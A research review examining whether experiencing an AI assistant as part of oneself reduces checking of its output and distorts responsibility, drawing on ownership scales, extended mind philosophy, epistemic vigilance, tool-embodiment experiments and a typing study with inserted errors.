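# Does treating AI as part of oneself weaken vigilance and the assignment of blame?

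## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Self-extension means experiencing an object or system as part of oneself. Psychologists have long described it for possessions and tools, and some people now say an AI assistant feels more like part of their own mind than like an adviser. These people may check the system's output less than they should and misjudge who is responsible when it is wrong.

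A consultant sends a client a market report drafted by an AI assistant, which the consultant has used every day for a year and calls part of how they think. The report gives a growth rate of 13 percent where the source table has 3.1 percent, and the client orders far too much stock. The consultant may never have opened the table, and may also blame the software for the whole mistake when the client complains. Either failing can occur without the other. For example, a consultant who never checked the table might still accept full responsibility. Evidence that people check less when they treat AI as part of themselves therefore wouldn't show that they also assign blame wrongly, so the two halves of the claim need separate tests.

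### Three feelings that studies run together

The consultant might say "this assistant is mine", "this report is mine" or "this assistant is part of me". Only the last expresses self-extension. The first two express psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. The first is about the system, and the second is about its output.

Researchers define psychological ownership differently. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines it as the feeling that something is "mine", independent of legal title. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) defines it as a relation in which a person comes to experience the object as an extension of the self, which combines "mine" and "part of me".

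There is decent evidence that feeling something is "mine" and feeling it is "part of me" are distinct. Iseki, Sasaki and Kitagami (2022), in *Development of a Japanese version of the Psychological Ownership Scale*, asked two samples of more than 830 people each to rate nine statements about a cherished possession. Statements such as "I feel like I own that" formed one cluster, and statements such as "That is part of who I am" formed another. The two scores correlated at only 0.39 and 0.37, so either one accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in the other. Feeling in control of the object correlated strongly with "mine" (0.62 and 0.48) and weakly with "part of me" (0.21 and 0.24). The exact figures may not carry over to software. But Iseki and colleagues also point out that the most widely used ownership scale has no "part of me" statement, so a high score on it for an AI assistant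 is poor evidence of self-extension.

Feelings of ownership over the output can also diverge from the other feelings. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* analyses student accounts in which those who handed most of the work to an AI described weaker ownership of the result, because they had controlled less of it and knew it less well. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) recounts an experiment with AI-written postcards in which people felt little ownership of the message but still did not name the AI as its author, a pattern known as the AI ghostwriter effect. The paper's own subject is interfaces that raise ownership by getting people to write longer prompts, so an experimenter can change ownership without changing how close the software seems. Personalizing the system may not be enough to raise ownership. *Vibe Interventions*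 (2026) cites earlier work in which more influence over a generated text increased ownership of it, but personalization alone did not.

Some ownership scales already include responsibility, which is a worse problem for the present question. The three ownership items in *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) include "I am totally accountable for the text", and *Beyond prompt engineering*, on music that students made with generative AI, counts accountability as one of three dimensions of ownership. If a study using such a scale finds that people who feel more ownership accept more responsibility, that is partly because the ownership score already includes responsibility.

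### Measuring "part of me"

Most attempts to measure closeness to an AI borrow from research on couples and friends. Self-expansion theory holds that people in close relationships include the other person's abilities, resources and outcomes in their idea of themselves. Its standard measure is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, on which people choose which of seven pairs of circles, from separate to almost fully overlapping, best describes the relationship. This takes less than a minute. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, tested the scale on 772 American adults and found that it correlated at 0.85 with an index they built from several longer closeness questionnaires.

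That result is good for a measure of closeness between people, but it makes the circles ambiguous for AI. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) uses them with users of AI companions, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses them beside a separate rating from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". Someone who picks heavily overlapping circles for a companion may mean that they are fond of it, while the consultant who picks the same circles may mean that they cannot tell which parts of the analysis are their own.

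In *Beyond Overlap*, He, Lee and Yao (2026) tried to improve on the single picture with a scale of four, which show how much the circles for "me" and "AI" overlap, how close they are, how central the AI is and how large it is. Among 195 Chinese students, the four items were internally consistent (reliability 0.82). They also correlated more strongly than the overlap picture alone with related measures such as dependence and AI identity, the paper's term for treating one's use of AI as integral to who one is. He and colleagues distinguish including AI in the self from attachment to an AI, dependence on it, and extended cognition, which means using an AI to support one's thinking without making it part of one's idea of oneself. The separation is less clear in the data, where inclusion correlated at 0.71 with AI identity after correction for measurement error.

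Treating AI as part of oneself should be distinguished from extended cognition, because a system can help a person think without the person feeling that it is part of them. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers on AI and the self, 69 of which treat AI at least in part as a bounded tool that extends reasoning but stays outside the user's identity.

To compute a trait-overlap score, a researcher asks a person to rate themselves and the machine on the same list of traits, such as "careful" or "friendly", and measures how closely the two profiles match. The score is harder to fake than an answer to a direct question about the relationship, but it can't be used to distinguish resembling the machine from feeling that it is part of oneself. Two careful colleagues would score high even if neither felt part of the other. Liking the machine can also affect the score. *Self extension into robots*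 (Groom, 2010), an experiment with 96 participants, found that the same features of a robot raised both self-extension and favorable evaluations of it.

People's answers may also depend on when they are asked. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, observes that a remotely driven robot can seem like part of oneself while one drives it, although nobody believes on reflection that it is. A questionnaire at the end of a session will mostly measure the reflective view, but people decide whether to check the AI's output while they are working.

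Several neighboring terms recur in this research, each with its own usual measure.

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool embodiment | The brain and body treat a tool in use as if it were part of the body | Shifts in reaching, or in where people locate a touch, after using the tool |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of being the one who causes an action and its effects | Ratings of control; how short the gap between action and effect seems |
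| Automation complacency | Monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants | Eye tracking or logged checks, set against an optimal rate |
| Automation bias | Following an automated recommendation in place of seeking or weighing other evidence | Errors made when the recommendation is wrong and contrary evidence is at hand |
| Overreliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong and that the person could have rejected | Share of wrong outputs accepted, among tasks within the person's ability |
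| Self-serving attribution | Crediting oneself for success and blaming something else for failure | Difference between credit taken after success and blame taken after failure |

The time-gap measure of agency relies on an illusion in which a voluntary action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, caution that it was built for single actions with immediate effects, and that researchers cannot assume it captures authorship of a long text.

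### When less checking is a fault

Vigilance has two parts: how often a person checks an output, and how often a check catches an error that is there. Together with the system's error rate they determine how many errors get through:

missed errors = error rate × (1 − checking rate × detection rate)

Suppose 50 of the assistant's 1,000 figures are wrong, and checking a wrong figure reveals the error 80 percent of the time. If the consultant checks 60 percent of the figures, 26 errors go uncaught on average. If the consultant checks only 40 percent, 34 do. The same increase would occur if the consultant still checked 60 percent but skimmed, catching only about 53 percent of the errors in the figures checked. A study that counts only missed errors therefore cannot show whether people checked less often or less carefully. The calculation also assumes that people choose which figures to check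 at random. If they check the ones that look odd, and those are wrong more often, fewer errors get through than it predicts.

Checking costs time, so the best rate is seldom 100 percent. A simple rule is to check when

error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong figure costs $500, a check costs $5 of the consultant's time, and a check again catches 80 percent of errors. If the probability of error is 2 percent, a check saves $8 on average, which is more than it costs, but at 1 percent it saves only $4. The break-even point is 1.25 percent. A consultant who skips the check at 1 percent has done nothing wrong, even if the figure turns out to be false. The calculation has to include everyone's losses, however. If the client bears the $500 and the consultant only the $5, a consultant who counts only their own costs will never check.

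This is why definitions of complacency refer to a standard. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew et al., 2019) reports broad agreement that complacency means monitoring below a normative or optimal rate, and notes that attending to other tasks may be rational when the automation is very reliable. Some researchers would infer complacency only once an operator has missed a failure, which Merritt et al. find somewhat circular. That approach also misses most lapses when errors are rare. At a 2 percent error rate, 98 of every 100 wrongly skipped checks do no harm. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* (Maier, 2026) similarly treats handing mental work to AI as a problem when it weakens people's monitoring of their own work.

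A finding that people with high self-extension check less would not be enough to support the claim, because long experience could produce both the closeness and a justified drop in checking. After a year of daily use, the consultant may feel that the assistant is part of them and also know, correctly, that it rarely gets figures wrong. A study would have to show that people check less than is justified by the assistant's actual error rate, the loss from an error and the effort of checking, and that feeling the assistant is part of them causes this shortfall.

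### What counts as misassigned responsibility

Responsibility is misassigned when a person's share does not match their control over the outcome or their ability to prevent it. The consultant had the source table, could have compared the two numbers in a minute, and decided when the report went out, so a large share belongs to the consultant, regardless of how writing the report felt. Hong and colleagues likewise argue that someone who checked, approved or published a text may have a duty to account for it even if they feel little ownership of it.

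People can also blame the human too much. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, separate the role an organization gives an operator from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to the outcome. Douer, Redlich and Meyer, in *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, applied the model to a common fault in a dairy's control room. The automation was so much more capable than the operator that the operator did best by complying with it, so the operator's causal responsibility was zero. Managers and other outside observers assigned the operator much more. The zero depends on the operator having nothing useful to add, so it doesn't carry over to the consultant, who can check the table with one click.

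People do not assign responsibility strictly by causal contribution. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, review models in which a person's responsibility depends on whether their contribution made a difference, and point out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when it made none. An experimenter therefore has to define correct blame before collecting ratings, because otherwise any unwelcome answer could be counted as a misassignment.

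The ratings also should not have to add up to 100 percent. If a senior partner also read the draft with the table at hand and let the figure through, the consultant's failure to check is just as serious. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults rate the responsibility of a human reviewer and an AI on separate seven-point scales after a flawed legal decision. As the AI's role in the story grew from document search to most of the analysis, the human's average rating fell by 1.69 points, from 5.56 to 3.87, while the AI's rose by 2.77, from 1.99 to 4.76. If participants had been asked to divide 100 points between the two, the changes would have had to be equal in size. The drop in the human's rating is not in itself an error, since the reviewer in the later versions also had less authority and fewer chances to step in.

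### What a decisive experiment would need

Hardly any studies directly vary self-extension, the feeling that an AI is part of oneself. A decisive study would randomly assign people to conditions that make the same assistant feel more or less like part of them, while keeping its accuracy and what people know about its accuracy the same. It would use separate questions, some asked during the task, to test whether the conditions changed the feeling that the assistant is "part of me" but did not change the feeling that it is "mine" or how much people like and trust it. Because these feelings tend to rise together, the study would also need a comparison group in which people come to like and trust the assistant more without feeling that it is part of them. If people in that group reduce their checking of the assistant's work just as much, self-extension is not the explanation.

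The assistant's work would contain planted errors at a known rate, and the stakes and the effort of checking would vary so that checking is worthwhile in some cases and not in others. The software should log each check and whether it caught an error. Measuring missed errors alone would require a much larger sample. At conventional levels of significance and power, detecting a fall in checking from 60 to 40 percent takes about 97 people per group, each observed once. Detecting the resulting rise in missed errors, from 2.6 to 3.4 percent of outputs, takes roughly 7,100 outputs per group.

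In two laboratory experiments reported in *Theoretical, measured, and subjective responsibility in aided decision making*, Douer and Meyer compared the responsibility their model predicted with how much people actually took on and how much they said they had. A test of self-extension could build on this design by adding separate ratings of how responsible the person, the AI and its developer were, after successes as well as failures. It would include both errors that a check could have caught and errors that no user could have found. People who judge responsibility well should take more blame for the catchable errors, and the test is whether this difference shrinks as the assistant comes to feel like part of them.

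## Theoretical arguments that self-extension lowers or raises vigilance

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a tool can be part of a person's mind. It compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her, and it makes no difference in itself whether the information is inside or outside the skull.

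Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. When he finds an entry, he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as arguable, since people might also acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They expected the Internet to fail the test for most people, except perhaps someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. The consultant who has used an AI assistant every day for a year reasonably fits that description.

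### Low vigilance by definition

Under the third condition, a resource belongs to a person's mind only if the person endorses its contents automatically, so people whose assistant belongs to their mind accept its output without checking, by definition. If a researcher selected "extended" users by asking whether they accept the assistant's answers without question, and then found that they seldom check, the result would only reflect how the users were selected.

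The claim about self-extension is not circular in this way, because self-extension is a feeling and the extended mind argument is not about feelings. Otto has to read his entry while Inga remembers, and Clark and Chalmers ask why this difference in experience should matter to whether something is a belief. They do conclude that Otto himself, not only his mind, extends into the notebook. But Otto could meet all four conditions while thinking of it as an ordinary notebook, and the consultant could feel that the assistant is part of them and still check every figure. Whether the feeling reduces checking is a factual question that the philosophical argument does not settle.

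Automatic endorsement is also a doubtful test of what belongs to the mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes an imaginary man called Dotto who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. Dotto's recollections are surely still part of his mind. If so, people can doubt and check something that is part of them.

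The fourth condition may matter more for AI than Clark and Chalmers expected. Otto doesn't check entries when he reads them, but he judged each one when he wrote it down. That judgment can be wrong. In a variant of the story, Twin Otto wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes the museum is there and walks to the wrong place. But he had a chance to get it right when he wrote the entry. The consultant's assistant produces figures that nobody has endorsed. If the consultant treats them as Otto treats his entries, the client receives a 13 percent growth rate that nobody has judged.

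### Checks that people aim at others

People don't usually treat what others tell them as Otto treats his notebook. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. They describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust itself. People walking through a crowd trust each other not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing that they do.

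Some of these checks concern the source, such as whether a speaker is competent and honest. Others concern the content, which the hearer compares with what they already believe. According to Sperber and colleagues, content checks take little effort because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, and contradictions tend to become apparent in the process.

Perception can change a belief without the deliberation that testimony can require. Someone who thinks Joan is in the garden and then hears her talking in the living room changes their mind at once. But someone who thought Gil was in his early twenties, and hears from Lucy that he must be over thirty, has to decide whether to trust Lucy or their own impression.

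This suggests how self-extension could lower vigilance. If an assistant no longer feels like someone else, people may treat its output like a memory or a perception and never check the source. Sperber and colleagues were not writing about AI, so this is an extrapolation, and it covers only part of vigilance. People could well keep checking the content, because the consultant still has to read and understand the report. A growth rate of 1,300 percent would look absurd whatever its source, but 13 percent would look plausible unless the consultant happened to know that the market was sluggish, so only doubt about the source would lead them to check the table. If the extrapolation is right, people high in self-extension should still catch implausible errors but miss more of the plausible ones.

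The same pattern has a rival explanation. Sperber and colleagues hold that the main danger in communication is deception, because people's interests differ, and that incompetence is a lesser problem. An assistant that seems to have no interests may therefore arouse little suspicion, even in someone who regards it as only a tool. To attribute the pattern to self-extension, researchers would have to compare people who feel that the assistant is part of them with people who see it as a separate but harmless tool.

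Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, apply epistemic vigilance to generative AI, defining it as a sustained readiness to evaluate output instead of adopting it. They worry that people treat fluent output as the product of real intellectual work, and that this impression deepens with use. Their example is a graduate student who drafts a review article with a language model, polishes it and then struggles to defend its central argument. The student has lost vigilance, but this could happen without the student feeling that the model is part of them. Since self-extension probably also grows with use, a study that only follows people over time could easily mistake one process for the other.

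### Tools that drop out of attention

A person may also fail to check a tool because they have stopped noticing it. Philosophers call a tool transparent when a skilled user is no longer aware of it while using it. This differs from the other common sense of the word, in which a system is transparent if people can understand how it works. Heidegger's example is a carpenter who attends to the job rather than the hammer, and Merleau-Ponty's is a blind person who perceives the street through a cane without perceiving the cane. Interface designers often take this invisibility as a sign of good work. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, argues that they should be more wary of it when the tool contains AI.

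The argument starts from a neural network that had learned to sort pictures into cars and not-cars. When researchers altered pictures of cars in ways too small for a person to see, the network classified them as not-cars. Developers can train a network on such altered pictures, but Wheeler suspects that mismatches will then turn up elsewhere. Unlike a hammer, a smart tool has categories of its own, and if its user no longer notices the tool, odd classifications can steer what the user does until it is too late to put things right.

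Wheeler's remedy is to design for "music not muzak". The Muzak company piped music into workplaces to even out workers' energy over the day, and intended them to hear it without listening. Ordinary music attracts attention without interrupting what people are doing. Similarly, a driver can follow a map application's spoken directions without breaking off from driving, and can also notice when one is wrong. Wheeler is content for simpler tools to go unnoticed.

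How far this applies to the consultant depends on the interface. Wheeler grants that people are more likely to notice a system they converse with than information projected into their field of view. An assistant that fills a window with text is hard to overlook, while software that fetches and reformats figures in the background is much closer to what Wheeler has in mind.

Wheeler assumes that a tool has to be transparent to be part of the mind, so following his design advice and making the tool noticeable would also put it outside the mind. Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject this assumption in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. If they are right, a tool can be part of someone's mind while the person is well aware of it, and a designer need not choose between integrating the tool and keeping the user attentive to it. An experiment should then vary how noticeable an assistant is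 separately from how much it feels like part of the user.

Clark has taken the opposite side on how such tools should be designed. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Carter, Clark and Palermos write that mind-extending tools should bypass the "epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, careful attention. But they also discuss epistemic hygiene, roughly the practice of being careful about what one comes to believe, and they note that deep networks learn solutions that are opaque even to their developers. The two positions would be compatible if a person vetted a tool before relying on it, tested it now and then, and used it without checking in between.

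This kind of hygiene has a limit. Suppose again that 50 of the assistant's 1,000 figures are wrong and that a check catches 80 percent of errors. If the consultant audits 100 figures at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 98 percent, but on average they will catch only four of the 50. An audit is a good way to find out how far to trust a tool, but it leaves the client exposed to nearly all the errors.

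### Whether generative AI can meet the conditions

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, deny that a well-used language model extends the mind in the classical sense. Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but they argue that people should fact-check a language model, because models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. A model used this way fails the third condition: "it is consulted, not extended." They call instead for calibrated endorsement, which means accepting an answer only as readily as its chance of being right warrants.

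This argument is about how people should use AI, and many don't use it that way. A user who accepts everything satisfies the third condition. On the classical conditions, a language model therefore becomes part of someone's mind only if that person uses it badly, which is an odd result. Margondai and colleagues avoid it by adopting Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notion of "AI extenders". An extender can be part of a person's thinking without the person automatically endorsing its output. It brings other risks: the person may lose unaided ability or become dependent on the tool, or someone may manipulate them through it.

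The argument also depends on the error rate, which varies with the model and the task. For the consultant's figures, the break-even error rate was 1.25 percent. If the assistant stayed below that on some task, it would be sensible to accept its answers unchecked, as Otto does with his notebook.

Some systems resemble the notebook more closely than others. Margondai and colleagues mention work by Clark, Smart and Clowes that finds a structural match between the extended mind and language models that look things up in an external store. If the store holds the user's own notes, the user has endorsed that material once, as Otto did. But they have not endorsed the sentences the model writes from those notes, so the answer could still misquote a figure.

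### Integration with mutual regulation

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that AI is becoming part of people's thinking and ask how to make that safe. They argue that constraining AI as an external system cannot achieve this, because AI already affects what people attend to and how they see their options before they deliberate. Following earlier work, they call this influence System 0. A person supervising the AI is therefore doing so with habits of attention that the AI has already altered. They acknowledge that System 0 is a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly tested.

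Their alternative is "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other within one joint system. The person remains responsible for goals, values and interpretation, while the AI recognizes patterns and combines information quickly. They list three ways this can fail: misattribution, "cognitive surrender" (handing over judgment without reflection), and dependence on the AI as an oracle whose single answer replaces the several sources a search engine would show.

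In the paper's account, much of the danger comes from weakened source monitoring, the ability to keep track of whether one saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone. A user who leaves this to the AI may still feel that they understand, because there is always an explanation on the screen, but lose the ability to check it. Responsibility then becomes hard to locate and to contest. This is the closest the paper comes to linking vigilance and the assignment of blame, since losing track of where a claim came from would weaken both.

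Gutoreva and colleagues scatter their design principles through the paper. Collected, they come to this:

- The system should justify its answers and signal how uncertain they are.
- It should draw on diverse sources, let users compare them and show where information came from when possible.
- It should prompt users to verify when the stakes are high.
- Users should be able to see what the AI is attending to.

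For the consultant, this might mean a growth rate that links to the source table, and a reminder to open the table before sending the report to a client who will order stock based on it.

These proposals are sensible, but they would appeal just as much to someone who thinks of AI as an outside adviser. A provenance label works partly by reminding users that the text came from somewhere else. Even if the proposals reduce errors, that won't be evidence for the theory. The claim that external constraint cannot deliver safety also looks too strong. Software that blocked a report's release until its figures matched the source table would have caught the consultant's error, regardless of how the consultant felt about the assistant.

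Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has "not been directly validated" and remains descriptive until experiments isolate the processes it names. They suggest measuring, among other things, how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions. This measure would not be enough on its own, because a consultant who checks every figure and finds the assistant right agrees with it as much as one who never checks. The paper also cites a more useful distinction from decision theory, between relying on AI too much or too little overall and relying on it on the wrong occasions, as when someone delegates the right share of their work but still accepts wrong figures.

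### Why self-extension might raise care

There is a good case that self-extension raises vigilance, contrary to what most of the theories so far suggest, because people take care over things that reflect on them. If a consultant regards the assistant as part of how they think, the 13 percent is their own mistake, just as if they had misread the table. They can't tell the client, or themselves, that the software got it wrong, as they could if they regarded the assistant as an outside supplier. They therefore have more to lose from an error and more reason to look for one.

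Philosophers who accept the extended mind have little basis for denying that a tool's errors can be its user's own. In Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment, Twin Otto's notebook lists the wrong address for a museum, and that address is his own false belief. Wheeler argues that if an AI network's classifications count as part of what a person unconsciously believes, others may morally judge the person for acting on them as they would for acting on any other unconscious belief.

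A check should save more than it costs, and the two sides disagree about how self-extension affects the perceived saving. Suppose the consultant counts only their own losses, an error has a probability of 2 percent, and a $5 check again catches 80 percent of errors. The check is worthwhile for the consultant only if an error would do them more than $312.50 worth of harm, whether to their finances, reputation or feelings. Self-extension could raise the felt loss above that amount. It could also make an error seem less likely, if people rarely suspect their own thoughts. If it halved the perceived probability and doubled the felt loss, the two effects on checking would cancel out.

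Work on communication gives some support to the idea that felt loss matters. Sperber and colleagues discuss experiments in which Gilbert and colleagues taught people supposed Hopi words with statements such as "A Monishna is a star". Participants who were distracted while learning that a statement was false tended to remember it as true, which looked like evidence that people believe things by default. Hasson and colleagues later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Neither experiment involved AI or the self. But the contrast suggests that people examine a claim more closely when its being false would matter, as it always would to someone who takes the assistant's errors personally.

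An audience adds to the pressure to check. In a reply to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) argues that speakers are honest largely because their hearers are vigilant. The consultant hears from the assistant and speaks to the client, so a client who might look up the figure gives the consultant a reason to look it up first. But this applies to anyone who signs the report, including someone who thinks of the assistant as a supplier, so self-extension would have to produce care beyond what signing already does. Whether accountability makes people check more is a question for later trials.

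Closeness may also help people know where an assistant makes mistakes. People who know they are bad with names write them down, and someone who knows an assistant as well as their own memory may similarly know what to check. Suppose 45 of the 50 errors are among the 200 figures that come from tables. A consultant who has learned this and checks only those 200 will miss 14 errors on average, while one who checks 600 of the 1,000 figures at random will miss 26. A low checking rate is therefore not by itself a sign of poor vigilance.

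In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that anyone who sees relating to AI as if it were humanlike as a failure of discernment needs evidence for that view. They cite experiments in which the link between humanlike cues and excessive trust depended on context. Feeling that a system is humanlike is different from feeling that it is part of oneself, but the burden of proof seems the same.

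The case for greater care has weak points too. People may be lenient toward their own arguments, and identifying with the assistant would then make its arguments seem better than they are. And a person who feels exposed by an error may prefer to hide it.

### What each side predicts

As long as an AI assistant is part of a person's self, its mistakes are that person's own, however little they checked its work. Blame can be misplaced only if the boundary of the self moves to exclude the assistant.

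Wheeler's account offers one way that could happen. A tool becomes noticeable again when it malfunctions, and if transparency is necessary for being part of the mind, the tool stops being part of it at that moment. Discovering an error is a breakdown of this kind, so the consultant could experience the assistant as part of themselves throughout the drafting and as faulty software once the client complains. Success causes no breakdown, so the consultant would keep the credit. This would look like self-serving attribution, but it could happen without anyone looking for an excuse. Wheeler does not draw this conclusion, but it fits Takayama's observation that a remotely driven robot may feel like part of oneself only during the drive.

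| Outcome | If self-extension lowers vigilance | If self-extension raises care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | Fewer checks against outside sources | More checks, especially where an error would be embarrassing |
| Errors that get through | Mostly plausible ones | Fewer of every kind |
| Self-blame | Low if the error makes the AI feel separate again, high if it does not | High, even when blaming the AI would be easy |
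| Error reporting | Fewer reports, because people find fewer errors | More corrections before release; afterwards, either prompt admission or concealment |

Self-blame alone is a poor test of vigilance, because a careless person who identifies with the assistant may accept as much blame as a careful one. A study also has to measure whether people check the assistant's work.

Counts of reported errors can also mislead. Suppose an output contains 50 wrong figures and consultants catch 80 percent of the errors in the parts they check. A consultant who checks 60 percent of the output finds 24 errors on average, and one who checks 40 percent finds 16. If each reports 12, the totals match, but the first has withheld about half of the errors they found and the second about a quarter. Researchers need to know how many errors each person noticed to tell carelessness from concealment.

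Both arguments could also hold at different stages of the work. During drafting, when the assistant feels most like part of the consultant's own thinking, the consultant may stop checking sources. Just before sending the report, the consultant may think about the client reading it and start checking again, provided they still remember which figures came from the assistant.

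## Laboratory studies of tools that become part of the body

The theories above rely heavily on examples like hammers and canes, and neuroscientists have run experiments on simple hand tools since the 1990s. Using a tool for a few minutes can change how the brain represents the body. Almost none of these experiments looked at mistakes, so most of their evidence on vigilance comes from two less typical studies, one of typists and one of a faulty computer mouse.

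### Rakes, grabbers and rods

In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), Atsushi Iriki and colleagues describe how they trained macaques to pull in distant food with a rake and recorded the activity of single brain cells. Some cells responded both to touch on the hand and to things the monkey saw near the hand. Such a cell's visual receptive field is the area in which a sight triggers it. During tool use, these fields stretched to cover the whole length of the rake. Maravita and Iriki explain in *Tools for the body (schema)* (2004) that the training took about two weeks, but that five minutes of retrieving food was then enough to stretch the fields. Merely holding the rake did not stretch them. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the stretching faded when the monkeys went back to using their hands.

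In a later experiment the monkeys could see their hands only on a video monitor. Fields formed around the image of the hand and lengthened along the image of the rake. When the researchers showed only a spot at the rake's tip, much like a cursor, fields formed around the spot. This result is the closest the monkey work comes to software, and it suggests that something on a screen can count as part of the hand, at least if it moves when the hand moves.

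In people, the evidence comes from how they move after using a tool. Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009), in *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, had volunteers pick up objects with a 40-centimeter mechanical grabber. When the volunteers then reached with a bare hand, the arm had a lower top speed, reached it later and took longer to complete the movement. According to *Tool-use*, a review from the same laboratory, people with naturally long arms reach in much the same way. Twelve other volunteers, blindfolded, pointed to where they felt touches on the arm that used the grabber. They placed the elbow and the fingertip farther apart after using it than before. Training with an equally heavy weight on the wrist changed nothing, so tiredness does not explain the results. The changes after using the grabber lasted at least 10 to 15 minutes.

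In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, the neuroscientist Michael Arbib doubted this interpretation. He suggested that people might move less confidently after putting the grabber down, and that the blindfolded group's sense of space might have changed, rather than their sense of their arm. Cardinali replied that using the grabber had required no learning, and Maravita replied that only the features of movement linked to arm length had changed. Those replies answer the first objection better than the second. The dispute hardly matters for this report, because neither a change in the sense of the arm nor a change in the sense of space would show whether people check a tool's work.

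A tool can also extend the sense of touch. Miller, Montroni and colleagues, in *Supplementary Data to Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (2018), summarize six experiments in which people accurately located impacts on a wooden rod they were holding. They were as accurate as when locating taps on their own arm, according to *Tools*, a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute where the team worked. The rod vibrates differently depending on where something hits it, and touch sensors in the hand pick up the pattern. In a follow-up, 16 people compared pairs of touches on a one-meter rod and were 96 percent accurate with no practice. Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, extended the finding to a square board held in one hand. They contrast this result with earlier experiments in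 which people who only rested a hand on a tabletop were very poor at locating taps on it.

These experiments don't measure self-extension, because the effects they found didn't require anyone to feel that the tool was part of them. In Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*, Alessandro Farnè, the senior author of the rod studies, says that no participant thought the rod had "become part of their own body". *Bound by Experience* points out that researchers usually infer tool embodiment from behavior without asking people what they feel. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* warns against treating felt ownership, felt control and changes in movement as the same thing.

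These studies cast doubt on the assumption that people stop monitoring whatever becomes part of the body. The rod gave its users more information about what was happening along its length, and volunteers grasped objects as accurately after using the grabber as before. People monitor their own limbs all the time, mostly without noticing. If an AI assistant became like a limb, one might expect people to detect errors faster. Whether they would depends on what kind of monitoring a limb gets, which can be examined in typing.

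### Typists and doctored errors

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, psychologists at Vanderbilt University, published the typing experiment in 2010. They recruited people who typed more than 40 words a minute with all their fingers, and had them type words that then appeared on a screen. According to Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, the software inserted common typing errors into about 6 percent of the words, such as changing "sweat" to "swaet", and silently corrected about 45 percent of the typists' own errors.

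Logan and Crump then had two indications of whether a typist had noticed an error. Typists slow down just after hitting a wrong key, so the timing of the keystrokes shows whether the hands registered a mistake. The typists also reported whether they had typed each word correctly. The two came apart:

| What the fingers did | What the screen showed | Did typing slow down? | What typists generally reported |
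| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed correctly | Correct word | No | No error |
| Made an error | The error | Yes | Their own error |
| Typed correctly | An inserted error | No | Their own error |
| Made an error | The corrected word | Yes | No error |

Typing speed depended on what the typists had actually typed, while their reports of errors followed what appeared on the screen. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* cites a study by Snyder and colleagues that also found no slowing after inserted errors. Logan and Crump explain the results by proposing that skilled typing involves two loops, an inner one that controls the keystrokes and an outer one that compares the word on the screen with the intended word. Typists rely on the outer loop when they decide whether they made a mistake.

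After the test, Logan and Crump asked the typists whether they had noticed anything odd, first vaguely, then by suggesting that the computer might have corrected some words. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* reports that about 20 percent still said they had noticed nothing unusual. The vast majority had taken credit for the computer's corrections and accepted its errors as their own.

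The typists misassigned responsibility by blaming themselves for errors the computer had inserted, so their mistake wasn't self-serving. They also had little reason to suspect the computer. Word processors don't normally misspell words at random, so a typist who sees "swaet" can reasonably conclude that they typed it. The experiment didn't vary or measure how far the keyboard felt like part of the typist, so it can't show that self-extension caused the mistake. It does show that people can misjudge who made an error while their own hands react correctly to it.

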